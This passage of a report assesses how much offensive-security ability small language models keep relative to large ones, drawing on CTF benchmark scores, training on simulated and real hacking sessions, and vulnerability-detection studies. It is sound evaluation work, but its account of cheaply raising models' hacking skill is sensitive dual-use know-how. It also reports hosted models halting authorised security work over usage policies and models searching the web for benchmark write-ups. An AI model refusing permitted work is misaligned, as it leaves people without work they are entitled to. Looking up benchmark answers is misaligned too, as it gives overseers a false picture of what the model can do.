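How much of a large model's performance a small model keeps on a long task therefore depends heavily on whether it repairs mistakes as well as the large one does. The simple formula stops applying only if the model can detect that something went wrong, the mistake is reversible, and enough steps remain to fix it. A mistyped command usually meets all three conditions, because the machine returns an error message and the model can try again. If the model crashes the target or gets an account locked, it may not get another try. A wrong assumption about the target can be even worse, because it may produce no error message and the model can spend its remaining steps building on it.

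## Capture-the-flag results

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges provide the clearest published scores for small models on practical hacking tasks. In the three main collections, the model uses a Linux command line through a harness, so these challenges test procedural skill better than a written quiz does.

### Three levels of challenge

InterCode-CTF takes its challenges from picoCTF, a learning site for high-school students. NYU CTF Bench uses challenges from CSAW, a competition for university students. Cybench draws on four professional-level competitions. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repaired some faulty challenges in these collections and dropped 17 that wouldn't run, leaving 323.

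| Benchmark | Level | Challenges used | Human solving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 2 minutes to 6 hours |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours |

The times come from *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025). The Cybench times are records of how long the first team to finish took in the original competition. Such teams are unusually fast and their members may have split the work, so an ordinary expert working alone would need longer. Peters, a software engineer, estimated the other times with help from an AI model and covered only 50 of the NYU challenges.

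Peters gives a representative challenge from each collection. In the InterCode-CTF challenge, a server encrypts more than one message with the same key material, a textbook mistake. In the NYU challenge, the player has to spot a subtle bug in a home-made version of an old cipher. In the Cybench challenge, the player has to work out how a key-storage service checks whether it has seen a key before, then find a way to fool it. The first team to solve it took about 7.5 hours.

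### What Qwen3-8B solves as released

Qwen3-8B is a general-purpose model that Alibaba released in 2025. Zhuo and colleagues gave it one attempt at each challenge, with up to 40 turns. They published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Benchmark | Solved | Solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InterCode-CTF | 38 of 91 | 41.8% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 3 of 192 | 1.6% |
| Cybench | 2 of 40 | 5.0% |
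| All three | 43 of 323 | 13.3% |

The published average of 13.3% pools all the challenges. A plain average of the three percentages would be 16.1%. InterCode-CTF makes up 28% of the challenges but 88% of the 43 that Qwen3-8B solved, so the pooled figure mostly reflects the model's performance on high-school puzzles.

Qwen3-8B did worse on the university set (NYU) than on the professional one (Cybench). With so few successes, this could be chance, since two out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. But larger models also did worse on the NYU set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved 18.2% of the NYU challenges and 30.0% of Cybench.

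The mix of challenges probably explains part of this. About 20% of the NYU challenges and 5% of those in Cybench are binary exploitation, which means attacking a compiled program, often through a memory error. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, tested models on a separate collection and found binary exploitation the hardest category for nearly every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 14.7% of the binary exploitation challenges and 41.2% of the cryptography ones, while Qwen3-14B solved 1.8% and 14.0%.

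How hard a capture-the-flag challenge is for people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for models. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), this holds within Cybench, whose difficulty labels are based on how quickly people solved each challenge.

### Cyber-Zero: training on simulated sessions

Competition players often publish write-ups of their solutions, but the challenge servers tend to go offline soon afterwards. Cyber-Zero simulates the servers instead. Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 challenges, excluding competitions that appear in the three benchmarks. They then used a large model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, in two roles.

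As the player, the model received the challenge description but not the write-up or the flag, and it issued one command at a time. As the terminal, it had both the write-up and the flag, and it generated plausible output instead of running the commands on a real machine. If the player kept making mistakes, the terminal added a short hint. Without hints, the player rarely reached the flag.

The team generated three sessions per write-up. They kept a session only if the player recovered the exact flag, the format was correct and a language model judged the session consistent with the write-up. After they removed sessions that were too long to train on, 9,464 remained.

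Training on these records raised Qwen3-8B's scores to 64.8% on InterCode-CTF (59 challenges), 6.3% on NYU CTF Bench (12) and 10.0% on Cybench (4). The model solved 75 challenges in total, up from 43 before the training. InterCode-CTF, the high-school set, accounted for 21 of the 32 additional solves.

Part of what models learn from Cyber-Zero training may be how to work in this particular harness. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a model trained to fix software, solved nothing as released because it failed to follow basic instructions. After Cyber-Zero training, it scored 46.2%, 4.7% and 7.5% on the three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B, a related model, started at 34.1%, 2.0% and 0.0% and reached nearly the same scores after training (47.3%, 4.2% and 7.5%).

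That can't be the whole explanation for Qwen3-8B, which could already use the harness well enough to solve 38 high-school challenges. Zhuo and colleagues also observed that trained models coped better with noisy output and got stuck less often. These are procedural skills, which fits the idea that a small model can learn more of them. But the write-ups also contain security facts, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of learning those facts from the effect of learning procedures.

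### CTF-Dojo: fewer records from working challenges

A weakness of Cyber-Zero is that its simulated terminal can return incorrect output. CTF-Dojo uses working challenges instead. Zhuo and colleagues took 658 challenges from pwn.college, a teaching archive developed at Arizona State University, and had DeepSeek-V3-0324 write the files needed to run each one in an isolated container. They repeated this three times, and 650 passed automatic checks every time.

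DeepSeek-V3-0324 and another large model, Qwen3-Coder, then tried to solve the challenges, sometimes with a published solution as a hint. Together they solved 274. Over four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 when incidental details such as port numbers and file locations varied between attempts, compared with 169 when they stayed the same. One likely reason for the difference is that a fresh setup sometimes removed a configuration error that had made the challenge unsolvable.

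CTF-Dojo kept at most two successful sessions per challenge so that easy ones wouldn't dominate, which left 486 records. After training on them, Qwen3-8B solved 49 (53.8%), 8 (4.2%) and 4 (10.0%) of the challenges in the three benchmarks. CTF-Dojo achieved more than half of Cyber-Zero's gain (18 extra challenges compared with 32) with about a twentieth of the records.

Records of commands that were actually run seem to improve a model more, per record, than simulated ones. When Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, which would be roughly 950 records, its InterCode-CTF score fell slightly, from 60.4% to 58.2%. The 486 CTF-Dojo records raised the same model's score to 71.4%. This matters for small models because it makes security training cheap. Anyone who can get a few hundred verified sessions can noticeably improve a downloadable model, at least on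 easy challenges.

### What extra parameters add after training

Both projects also trained the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which exceed this report's size limit but share the design of the smaller versions. The table gives the number of challenges solved.

| Model | Security training | InterCode-CTF (of 91) | NYU CTF Bench (of 192) | Cybench (of 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
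| Qwen3-8B | None | 38 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | CTF-Dojo | 49 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cyber-Zero | 59 | 12 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | CTF-Dojo | 65 | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Cyber-Zero | 67 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 60 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | CTF-Dojo | 76 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Cyber-Zero | 75 | 26 | 7 |

After Cyber-Zero training, the 8B model solved 75 challenges, while the 32B model as released solved 71. So on these tests, a modest amount of security training improved results about as much as quadrupling the parameters.

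Security training also improved the larger models, and it did not close the gap between them and the 8B model. On the harder NYU university challenges, the gap widened. Cyber-Zero added 9 solved challenges for the 8B model, 14 for the 14B and 17 for the 32B, which increased the 32B model's lead over the 8B from 6 challenges to 14.

The trained 8B model matched its teacher, the many times larger DeepSeek-V3-0324, on the NYU benchmark, where each solved 12 challenges. The teacher did much better on the other two benchmarks, solving 75 and 11 challenges compared with the 8B model's 59 and 4.

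These counts come from one run per challenge, so small differences mean little. The 14B model beat the 32B model on Cybench before training and by one challenge after Cyber-Zero training, probably by luck. Qwen3-14B with Cyber-Zero training scored 9.9% on the NYU set when it always chose the most likely next token, but averaged 7.7% over several runs in which Zhuo and colleagues let it vary its choices.

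### A 4-billion-parameter specialist on guided Cybench questions

The company Alias Robotics published newer scores in October 2026. Mayoral-Vilches gave each model one attempt and at most five steps on each of Cybench's 171 guided questions, with extended reasoning switched off.

| Model | Total parameters | Solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, as released | 4 billion | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, as released | 8 billion | 12.7% |
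| alias3-micro (Qwen3.5-4B with security training) | 4 billion | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Undisclosed | 29.2% |
| alias3-mini | 30 billion | 40.9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 54.4% |
| alias3-max | 800 billion | 56.1% |

Security training took the 4-billion-parameter model from 13 correct answers to 36, which is much more than chance would explain. Its lead over Gemma 4 E4B is less certain. The difference is 8.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8, and the true margin is probably wider because questions from the same challenge tend to succeed or fail together. (Gemma's 12.7% doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 171, so it may be an average of several runs.)

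The comparison also includes Bonsai 2 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model compressed by its developer to 1.75 bits per parameter. It needs about 7 GB of memory, less than alias3-micro needs at 16 bits. It answered only 8.2% of the questions correctly, about the same as Qwen3.5-4B as released. Someone with a small graphics card would therefore have done better with the 4-billion-parameter specialist than with Bonsai. But Bonsai had no security training, so the test doesn't show which model would score higher if both had it.

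Alias Robotics makes the winning small model and the two larger models in the same family, and it chose the protocol and ran the tests. The company excluded Cybench from the training data, but it checked for overlap by task name, which could miss a write-up of a Cybench challenge under another title. It says that outsiders have confirmed the 21.1% under the same protocol, and it published the model's weights, so anyone can repeat the test.

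### Why Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 29.2%

Claude Opus 5.5, a leading large model, finished well behind a model with 30 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more than a year older, solved 30.0% of full Cybench challenges in one attempt, without guiding questions. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have become worse at this, so the low score is probably due more to the test than to Opus's ability.

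The two challenges Opus didn't run on are too few to explain its low score. The 40 challenges average 4.3 questions each, so it missed about nine questions, and answering them all correctly would have brought its score to only about 35%. The lack of extended reasoning doesn't look decisive either. When Mayoral-Vilches switched it on for Mistral Large 4 and alias3-max, their scores changed by at most one question, but that check didn't include Opus.

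Every model had the same five-step limit, and Mistral Large 4 still reached 54.4%. The limit could therefore explain Opus's score only if Opus uses its steps differently, for example by exploring more before it commits to an answer. Running out of steps can lower a score substantially. Kolibri-1, the mixture-of-experts model mentioned earlier, ran out before answering 117 of the 171 questions, and 22% of its commands exactly repeated the previous one. It also gave 50 wrong answers under the benchmark's standard rule for extracting answers, but in 41 of those cases the scoring code had mistaken a passing remark for the answer, often before the model had run any commands.

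Refusals may also explain some failures. Mayoral-Vilches complains that large hosted models sometimes stop partway through authorised security work because of their developers' usage policies. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes a milder version in GPT-OSS-120b, which sometimes gave general advice about a CTF without taking any steps to solve it. Both count as failures in a test that only checks answers.

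The most likely causes seem to be refusals or a working style that doesn't suit five short steps, but telling which would require Opus's transcripts. Either way, the protocol measures what a model will get done quickly in one harness. Mayoral-Vilches reasonably describes the scores as floors. They are useful for comparing a model before and after training because most other things stay the same.

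These results are much less useful for calculating retention. Alias3-micro keeps 72% of Opus's performance and 39% of Mistral Large 4's. Even 39% is probably too high, since guided mode prevents most of the compounding of errors that hurts small models on long tasks.

### Simulated networks and an older benchmark

In *DefenderBench*, Zhang, Côté and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat older small models in a text game that simulates a computer network. The model starts on one machine and has up to 100 steps to take over the rest, for example by logging in to another machine with a leaked password. Its score is the share of machines it controls at the end, averaged over five runs. They used two networks, a regular chain of 12 machines and a less predictable layout called the CTF network. They also gave the models a four-option multiple-choice quiz on cyber threats.

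| Model | Chain network | CTF network | Threat quiz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices | 19.4% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.3% | 16.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7% | 16.7% | 58.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | 8.3% | 16.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.6% | 16.7% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.8% | 44.4% | 69.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 74.2% |

On the CTF network, all four small models did worse than a program that chose actions at random. Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini scored 8.3% on the chain network, or one machine in twelve, so they generally did not get beyond the machine they started on. Factors other than size also matter, because OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest reasoning models of 2024, scored about 17% on both networks.

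Phi-3.5-mini's retention relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 93% on the quiz and below zero on both networks. This counts against the argument that small models keep procedural skill better than facts. The quiz may not test rare facts well, since recognising the right answer among four is easier than recalling it. But the small models failed the game even though it requires very few facts, because the instructions list the possible actions and the game describes the network as the model discovers it.

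Two further experiments suggest that the small models lacked the ability to turn information into a sequence of sensible actions. When Zhang and colleagues gave models the web page behind each quiz question, Llama 3.2 3B gained 27 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 22, although Llama 3.2 1B got worse, probably because the pages were too long for it. So a 3-billion-parameter model could use the information it was given about as well as a large one when a single answer was enough. When they instead told models to think step by step before each action, GPT-4o's average over the two networks rose by 17 points, while none of the small models gained more than about 2.

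The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) found much the same a year earlier. It tested 14 models on 15 new challenges, written so that models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model publicly known to have fewer than ten billion parameters. The smaller models failed most of the challenges, even though a model got credit for a challenge if any run succeeded under any of several prompts. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but using new challenges is still valuable. Peters considers it nearly certain that many of the challenges in InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench appeared in models' training text, and several times caught models searching the web for write-ups.

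### The gap grows on harder challenges

Retention, the small model's score divided by the large model's, shows how the gap between them changes with difficulty. It needs no correction for guessing, which earns almost nothing on a CTF. In the results Zhuo and colleagues published with CTF-Dojo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 79 challenges from InterCode-CTF, 35 from NYU CTF Bench and 12 from Cybench.

| Small model and reference | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
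| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B as released, against Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 9% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B with Cyber-Zero, against Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 34% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B with Cyber-Zero, against Qwen3-32B with Cyber-Zero | 79% | 46% | 57% |

In every row, the small model keeps a much larger share of the reference score on the high-school challenges than on the other two sets. The last row is the cleanest comparison because both models come from the same family and had the same security training and harness. The Cybench figures are based on very few successes, so their difference from the NYU figures isn't meaningful. The reference scores are also a little uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pooled score is 39.0% in the CTF-Dojo paper and 43.3% in the Cyber-Zero paper, a difference of 14 challenges, even though both used the same harness. Using the higher figure would slightly lower the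 small model's share.

The percentage-point gap between Qwen3-8B as released and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was widest on the easy set, InterCode-CTF, at 45 points, compared with 17 on the NYU set and 25 on Cybench. The gap was smaller on the harder sets because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed most of those challenges, which limited how far behind the small model could fall.

Newer large models now solve most Cybench challenges. Mayoral-Vilches reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 whole challenges with three attempts at each and up to 300 interactions per attempt. According to *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), which uses the same set-up, every major series of models is rapidly solving this benchmark. Qwen3-8B with security training solved 10% of Cybench in single attempts of 40 turns. The two models' budgets differ too much to calculate an exact performance ratio. More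 attempts would help the small model somewhat, but they are unlikely to bring it near 80%, because Zhuo and colleagues saw the benefit of extra attempts diminish by the fifth.

An 8-billion-parameter model with security training can do most of what large models do on puzzles that take a person a few minutes. On challenges that take skilled teams hours, it solves a few, and it can probably do a smaller share of what the best models can do than it could in 2025. Peters estimated that the length of challenge large models can solve half the time was doubling about every five months, so small models would have to improve just as fast to keep the same share.

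## Finding vulnerabilities in code

Unlike a capture-the-flag challenge, real software may contain no flaw to find, and published tests differ a great deal in how much they tell the model beforehand. "Finding a vulnerability" can mean any of these tasks:

- **Judging a function.** The model gets one short piece of code and decides whether it is vulnerable.
- **Locating a known flaw.** The model gets a whole project (a repository), learns what kind of flaw it contains and has to find the right file.
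- **Discovering an unknown flaw.** The model gets a whole project, which may contain any kind of flaw or none.

Small models with security training do well when analyzing single functions, and one family locates flaws about as well as a leading large model. There is much less evidence on discovery, and the best-known experiment, by the security company AISLE, used no model known to be small.

### Two kinds of error

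Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of flawed code that a model flags, and specificity is the share of sound code that it does not flag. The false-positive rate is the share of sound code that the model wrongly flags, so a specificity of 95% means a false-positive rate of 5%. A model that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so neither measure is very useful alone.

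Small false-positive rates add up quickly in large projects. The kernel (the core) of the operating system FreeBSD has roughly 35,000 source files. If nearly all of them are sound, a 5% false-positive rate gives:

- 35,000 × 5% = 1,750 false alarms

Suppose 20 files are flawed and the model flags 18 of them, along with about 1,750 files with no flaw. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real, and checking the false ones at ten minutes each would take about 290 hours.

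Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It depends on how rare flaws are, so precision measured on a test where half the code is flawed is a poor guide to precision on real projects. Many papers combine precision and recall in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

### R2Vul: 1.5 billion parameters

In *R2Vul*, Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether single functions in five programming languages were vulnerable. They collected functions that programmers had changed while fixing publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Programmers often change unrelated code in the same update, so the team had GPT-4o rate how directly each function caused the flaw and kept only those with the top rating. Security experts on the team checked 100 of these labels and confirmed 93.

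A 32-billion-parameter teacher model then wrote two explanations for each function. The researchers gave it the true label for one and the opposite label for the other, so the second explanation argued plausibly for the wrong answer. The small model learned to prefer the explanations written from true labels.

As released, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model called nearly every C function vulnerable, giving 99% recall and 50% precision on a test where about half the functions were vulnerable. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family caught at most 8% of the vulnerable functions in any programming language. The table below shows the smaller model's scores after training. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming equal numbers of safe and vulnerable functions.

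| Language | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C# | 87% | 91% | 9% |
| Java | 92% | 80% | 24% |
| Python | 84% | 75% | 28% |
| JavaScript | 79% | 70% | 34% |
| C | 85% | 70% | 36% |

The C# figures come from only about two dozen vulnerable functions, so the others are a better guide.

The trained model had a higher F1 score than its teacher in every language. Size made little difference after training, with average F1 across the five languages rising only from 80.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 80.9% at 1.5 billion and 81.8% at 7 billion. Judging whether a function is vulnerable may need very little capacity. The models could also have done well by learning what risky code tends to look like, without working out whether a particular check was missing, because the safe functions in the test were generally not repaired versions of the vulnerable ones.

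The false-positive rates are far too high for scanning a large project. At the rate for C, 35,000 safe functions would produce about 12,600 false alarms, and a kernel with 35,000 files has many more functions. Weyssow and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by adding safe Java functions until there were ten for every vulnerable one, and F1 fell from 85% to 39%. If recall stayed at 92%, about three in four alarms were false.

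### VulnLLM-R: 7 billion parameters

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before giving its verdict on a piece of code. The training examples came from two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which each tried every sample eight times. The team kept the shortest reasoning that reached the right answer. When all attempts failed, they wrote advice on analysing that type of flaw and asked again, which produced about 30% more usable examples. They then trained the small model a second time on summaries of the reasoning, which made its answers much shorter.

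The training set had about 13,000 samples in Python, C and C++, and the test set had about 7,750 in those languages and Java. A model had to spot the flaw and name its type correctly. VulnLLM-R had a higher F1 score than both its teacher models and two commercial models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In two of Nie and colleagues' failed attempts, the detector learned the wrong thing. When they used only repaired functions as safe examples, the model learned shortcuts, since a repair often adds just one line. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. To earn full reward on a vulnerable sample, the model had to identify the right type of flaw. This was much harder than answering "safe", so the model began to miss far more vulnerabilities.

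### Code unlike the training data

R2Vul had encouraging results on vulnerabilities outside its training data. It caught 86% of 194 vulnerable functions whose catalogue entries were absent from that data, and 85% of 712 whose entries were present. However, new entries often describe familiar mistakes in new places, and the two other training methods in the comparison also did better on the unseen entries, so these were probably no harder than the rest. R2Vul also caught 50 of 53 vulnerable Java functions that Weyssow and colleagues labelled by hand from a separate collection. The safe functions in the Java test came from the original dataset, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on unfamiliar code.

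Nie and colleagues gave VulnLLM-R a harder version of this test. They kept six types of flaw in Python and 14 in C and C++ out of its training data, which included no Java. The model still did better on Java than the larger models. However, all the Java samples came from Juliet, a suite of purpose-built test programs. Juliet's C and C++ samples were in the training set, so the model had probably been trained on programs in a similar style.

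A more informative comparison is with a version trained to answer without reasoning, which did worse overall and especially on types of flaw it hadn't seen. This fits the idea that a small model can learn a procedure for checking code and apply it to new cases, which the argument about procedural skill depends on.

### Antares: locating a known kind of flaw

A model that is given a function to judge does not have to find it first. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) trained three very small models to search repositories for vulnerable code. The test has 500 tasks from 290 real repositories. The model gets a general description of a type of flaw, such as code injection, but no details of the particular vulnerability. It can run up to 15 read-only commands before it submits a list of files.

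The first stage of training used written security reasoning and recorded searches through code. The second stage used complete repositories and rewarded the models mainly for submitting the right files. The IBM models they started from scored close to zero.

The scores below are average F1 for the files submitted, and guessing would score close to zero. Retention is relative to GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

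| Model | Total parameters | F1 | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 0.229 | |
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 0.223 | 97% |
| Antares-1B | 1 billion | 0.209 | 91% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.186 | 81% |
| Antares-350M | 0.35 billion | 0.135 | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20.9 billion | 0.070 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, as released | 9 billion | 0.043 | 19% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, as released | 8 billion | 0.034 | 15% |

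Keeping 97% of GPT-5.5's score is very impressive for a model with 3 billion parameters, but all the scores are low. Antares had also trained with the same tools and the same limit of 15 commands, while GPT-5.5 was new to the set-up. Some of the other results look too odd to reflect ability alone. For example, GPT-5 scored 0.048, half as much as the smaller GPT-5 Mini. The two small models as released kept less than a fifth of GPT-5.5's score, and they are probably a better guide to how much ability a general-purpose model loses when it is shrunk.

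Scores depended heavily on the size of the repository. On the 20 tasks with less than 100 kilobytes of code, Antares-1B scored 0.843 and Antares-3B 0.828, the best results of any model. With 15 commands, a model can search most of a project that small. On repositories above 10 megabytes, which made up almost half the tasks, every model did far worse and GPT-5.5 moved ahead. Vijay and colleagues explain that in a large project the same suspicious pattern appears in many harmless places, and the model has to work out which one matters. Extra commands don't solve this, since GPT-5.5 gained only a little from 30 commands and scored much lower with 100.

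Every task contained a flaw, so answering "nothing found" always scored zero. The benchmark also has tasks with repaired code, but the team didn't run them, so Antares's specificity is unknown. Training may have lowered it, because it taught the models to submit something nearly every time. Antares-1B submitted nothing on only 0.6% of tasks.

Running all 500 tasks cost less than a dollar with Antares-3B and about $141 with GPT-5.5. The team released the two smaller Antares models for anyone to download and kept Antares-3B for internal use.

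### A small model on whole projects

VulnLLM-R is the best example of a model under ten billion parameters looking for flaws without being told where or what they are. Nie and colleagues put it in a harness that goes through a project function by function. For each function, the harness supplies code from three randomly chosen routes through the program to that function, and the model can retrieve other functions by name. They trained the model further on sessions that o3 had completed in the same harness.

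The model was tested on five projects, including a version of the web server Nginx to which the organisers of a US government competition had added vulnerabilities. Its recall was close to that of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same harness, with fewer false alarms. On FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, Claude flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions (55%) as vulnerable. The scoring favoured models that flagged many functions, because a vulnerability counted as found if the model flagged any function that the official repair had changed. A program that flagged 55% of functions at random would find about 80% of the vulnerabilities whose repair changed two functions (1 − 0.45² = 0.80).

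The small model fell behind mainly on Nginx, where some flaws involved pieces of code far apart from each other. O3 and Claude got several of these right without seeing the relevant code. Nie and colleagues suspect that the larger models remembered how Nginx works from their training. If so, remembered facts about one program helped with hacking, contrary to the argument that a model needs only the code it is shown. Nginx is very widely used, though, and a large model would have no such advantage on a company's private code.

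The system then found 15 previously unreported vulnerabilities in current versions of five popular projects. A small model can therefore discover real flaws, at least when a well-designed harness collects the code for it.

### Mythos and the isolated FreeBSD function

The larger public argument about small models and bug-finding began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The flaws it highlighted included a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD's file-sharing code and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a related operating system. Mythos found them by exploring the software with tools, after a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability.

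Fort, AISLE's founder, gave eight cheaper models the faulty FreeBSD function without the rest of its file. The function copies data from a network message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fits. All eight models found the flaw from a single prompt, without tools. However, the prompt told them that the function handles network data and that the sender controls its length, which largely explains why the missing check is dangerous.

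Two days later, after a reader on X reported a false alarm, Fort also ran most of the models on the repaired function. In a separate test on the OpenBSD flaw, Fort graded the answers from A to F.

| Model | Total parameters | Repaired FreeBSD function judged safe | OpenBSD grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120b | About 120 billion | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | 0 of 3 | A− |
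| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Undisclosed | Not run | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20.9 billion | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Undisclosed | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 2 of 3 | F |

Sensitivity on the FreeBSD function was 100%, but specificity on the repaired code was only 32% (6 correct runs out of 19). GPT-OSS-20b flagged the repaired code every time, so its detection of the original flaw doesn't show that it understood the flaw.

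The models usually justified the false alarm by arguing that the length might be negative and so pass the new check. FreeBSD declares the length as a type that can't be negative, but the models couldn't see that declaration because it is in another file. Even if the length could be negative, the argument would be wrong under C's standard rules for comparing numbers. Most of the models failed to apply these rules, which are common knowledge.

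The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because a model has to notice a missing check and also work out that a comparison gives the wrong result when very large numbers wrap around. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole chain, while Qwen3 32B, which had done fairly well on FreeBSD, called the code secure. Fort concluded that cyber ability is "jagged", meaning that a model's rank on one task is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

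A third test supported the same conclusion. It used a short Java program that looks vulnerable but discards the dangerous input before using it. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 recognized this, while GPT-OSS-120b and most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test did not. Fort described the pattern as close to inverse scaling, with smaller models ahead. One snippet is weak evidence for that, especially since it came from a public benchmark that Fort thought was almost certainly in large models' training data.

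### What AISLE meant by a small model

Fort described the smallest model in the test as having 3.6 billion active parameters, and later coverage repeated the number. That model is GPT-OSS-20b, which has 20.9 billion parameters in total. None of the downloadable models of known size that AISLE tested has fewer than ten billion parameters, so its findings about cheap models may not apply to models that small.

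### The whole-file scanner

The obvious objection to the first experiment was that somebody had already found the right function. AISLE replied with a scanner called nano-analyzer, which handles every file in a project separately. It works in three stages:

1. A model writes a short security briefing on the file, including where outside data enters it.
2. A second request gives the model this briefing and asks it to look for flaws. The prompt contains worked examples of common memory errors in C.
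3. The model reviews each finding sceptically over several rounds, with the results of text searches across the whole project. A final request decides whether to keep it.

AISLE first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair.

| Model | Flaw found in the original file | No alarm about it in the repaired file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 |
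| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b went from three false alarms in three runs to none, probably because of the review stage, but it also missed the real flaw once. The right-hand column counts only alarms about this flaw, so a model could have raised any number of other false alarms in the file and still scored three out of three.

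AISLE also tried the scanner on 15 vulnerabilities it had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The models reliably detected only a handful, and some were not detected by any model. AISLE acknowledged that such a simple scanner would probably miss many of the more complex vulnerabilities the company had found.

AISLE then used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model of that generation, to scan all 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, which took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, equal to at most about 3% of the number of files. AISLE ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several of these were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, in the same file-sharing system as the Mythos flaw, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. AISLE later gave GPT-OSS-20b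 the file containing the memory error, and the model found it in all three runs.

This is a real discovery result, and the FreeBSD scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the test runs together cost less than $100. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-5.4-nano, and the last stage relied on people and coding assistants rather than the scanner alone. The scan's sensitivity is also unknown, because nobody knows how many real flaws were among the findings that AISLE left unexamined.

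### Objections and Semgrep's test

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, written by a former penetration tester, raises several objections to AISLE's case. It points out that the OpenBSD prompt told the models to consider what happens when numbers wrap around, which is central to that flaw. It also notes that the FreeBSD flaw is a textbook mistake that models have probably seen many times in training, and that AISLE, in describing its scanner, doesn't claim that it found the OpenBSD flaw again. Fort conceded part of this in the original post, where he described the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

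AISLE also has a commercial interest, since it sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and concluded that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep, which ran the best-known counter-test, sells code-scanning software too.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, all large or of undisclosed size: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight attempts per test, with a plain request to find the vulnerability in the file. When given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 3 of 80 attempts across the two flaws, and none of those answers was complete. On the FreeBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of eight attempts, but only after first proposing something else.

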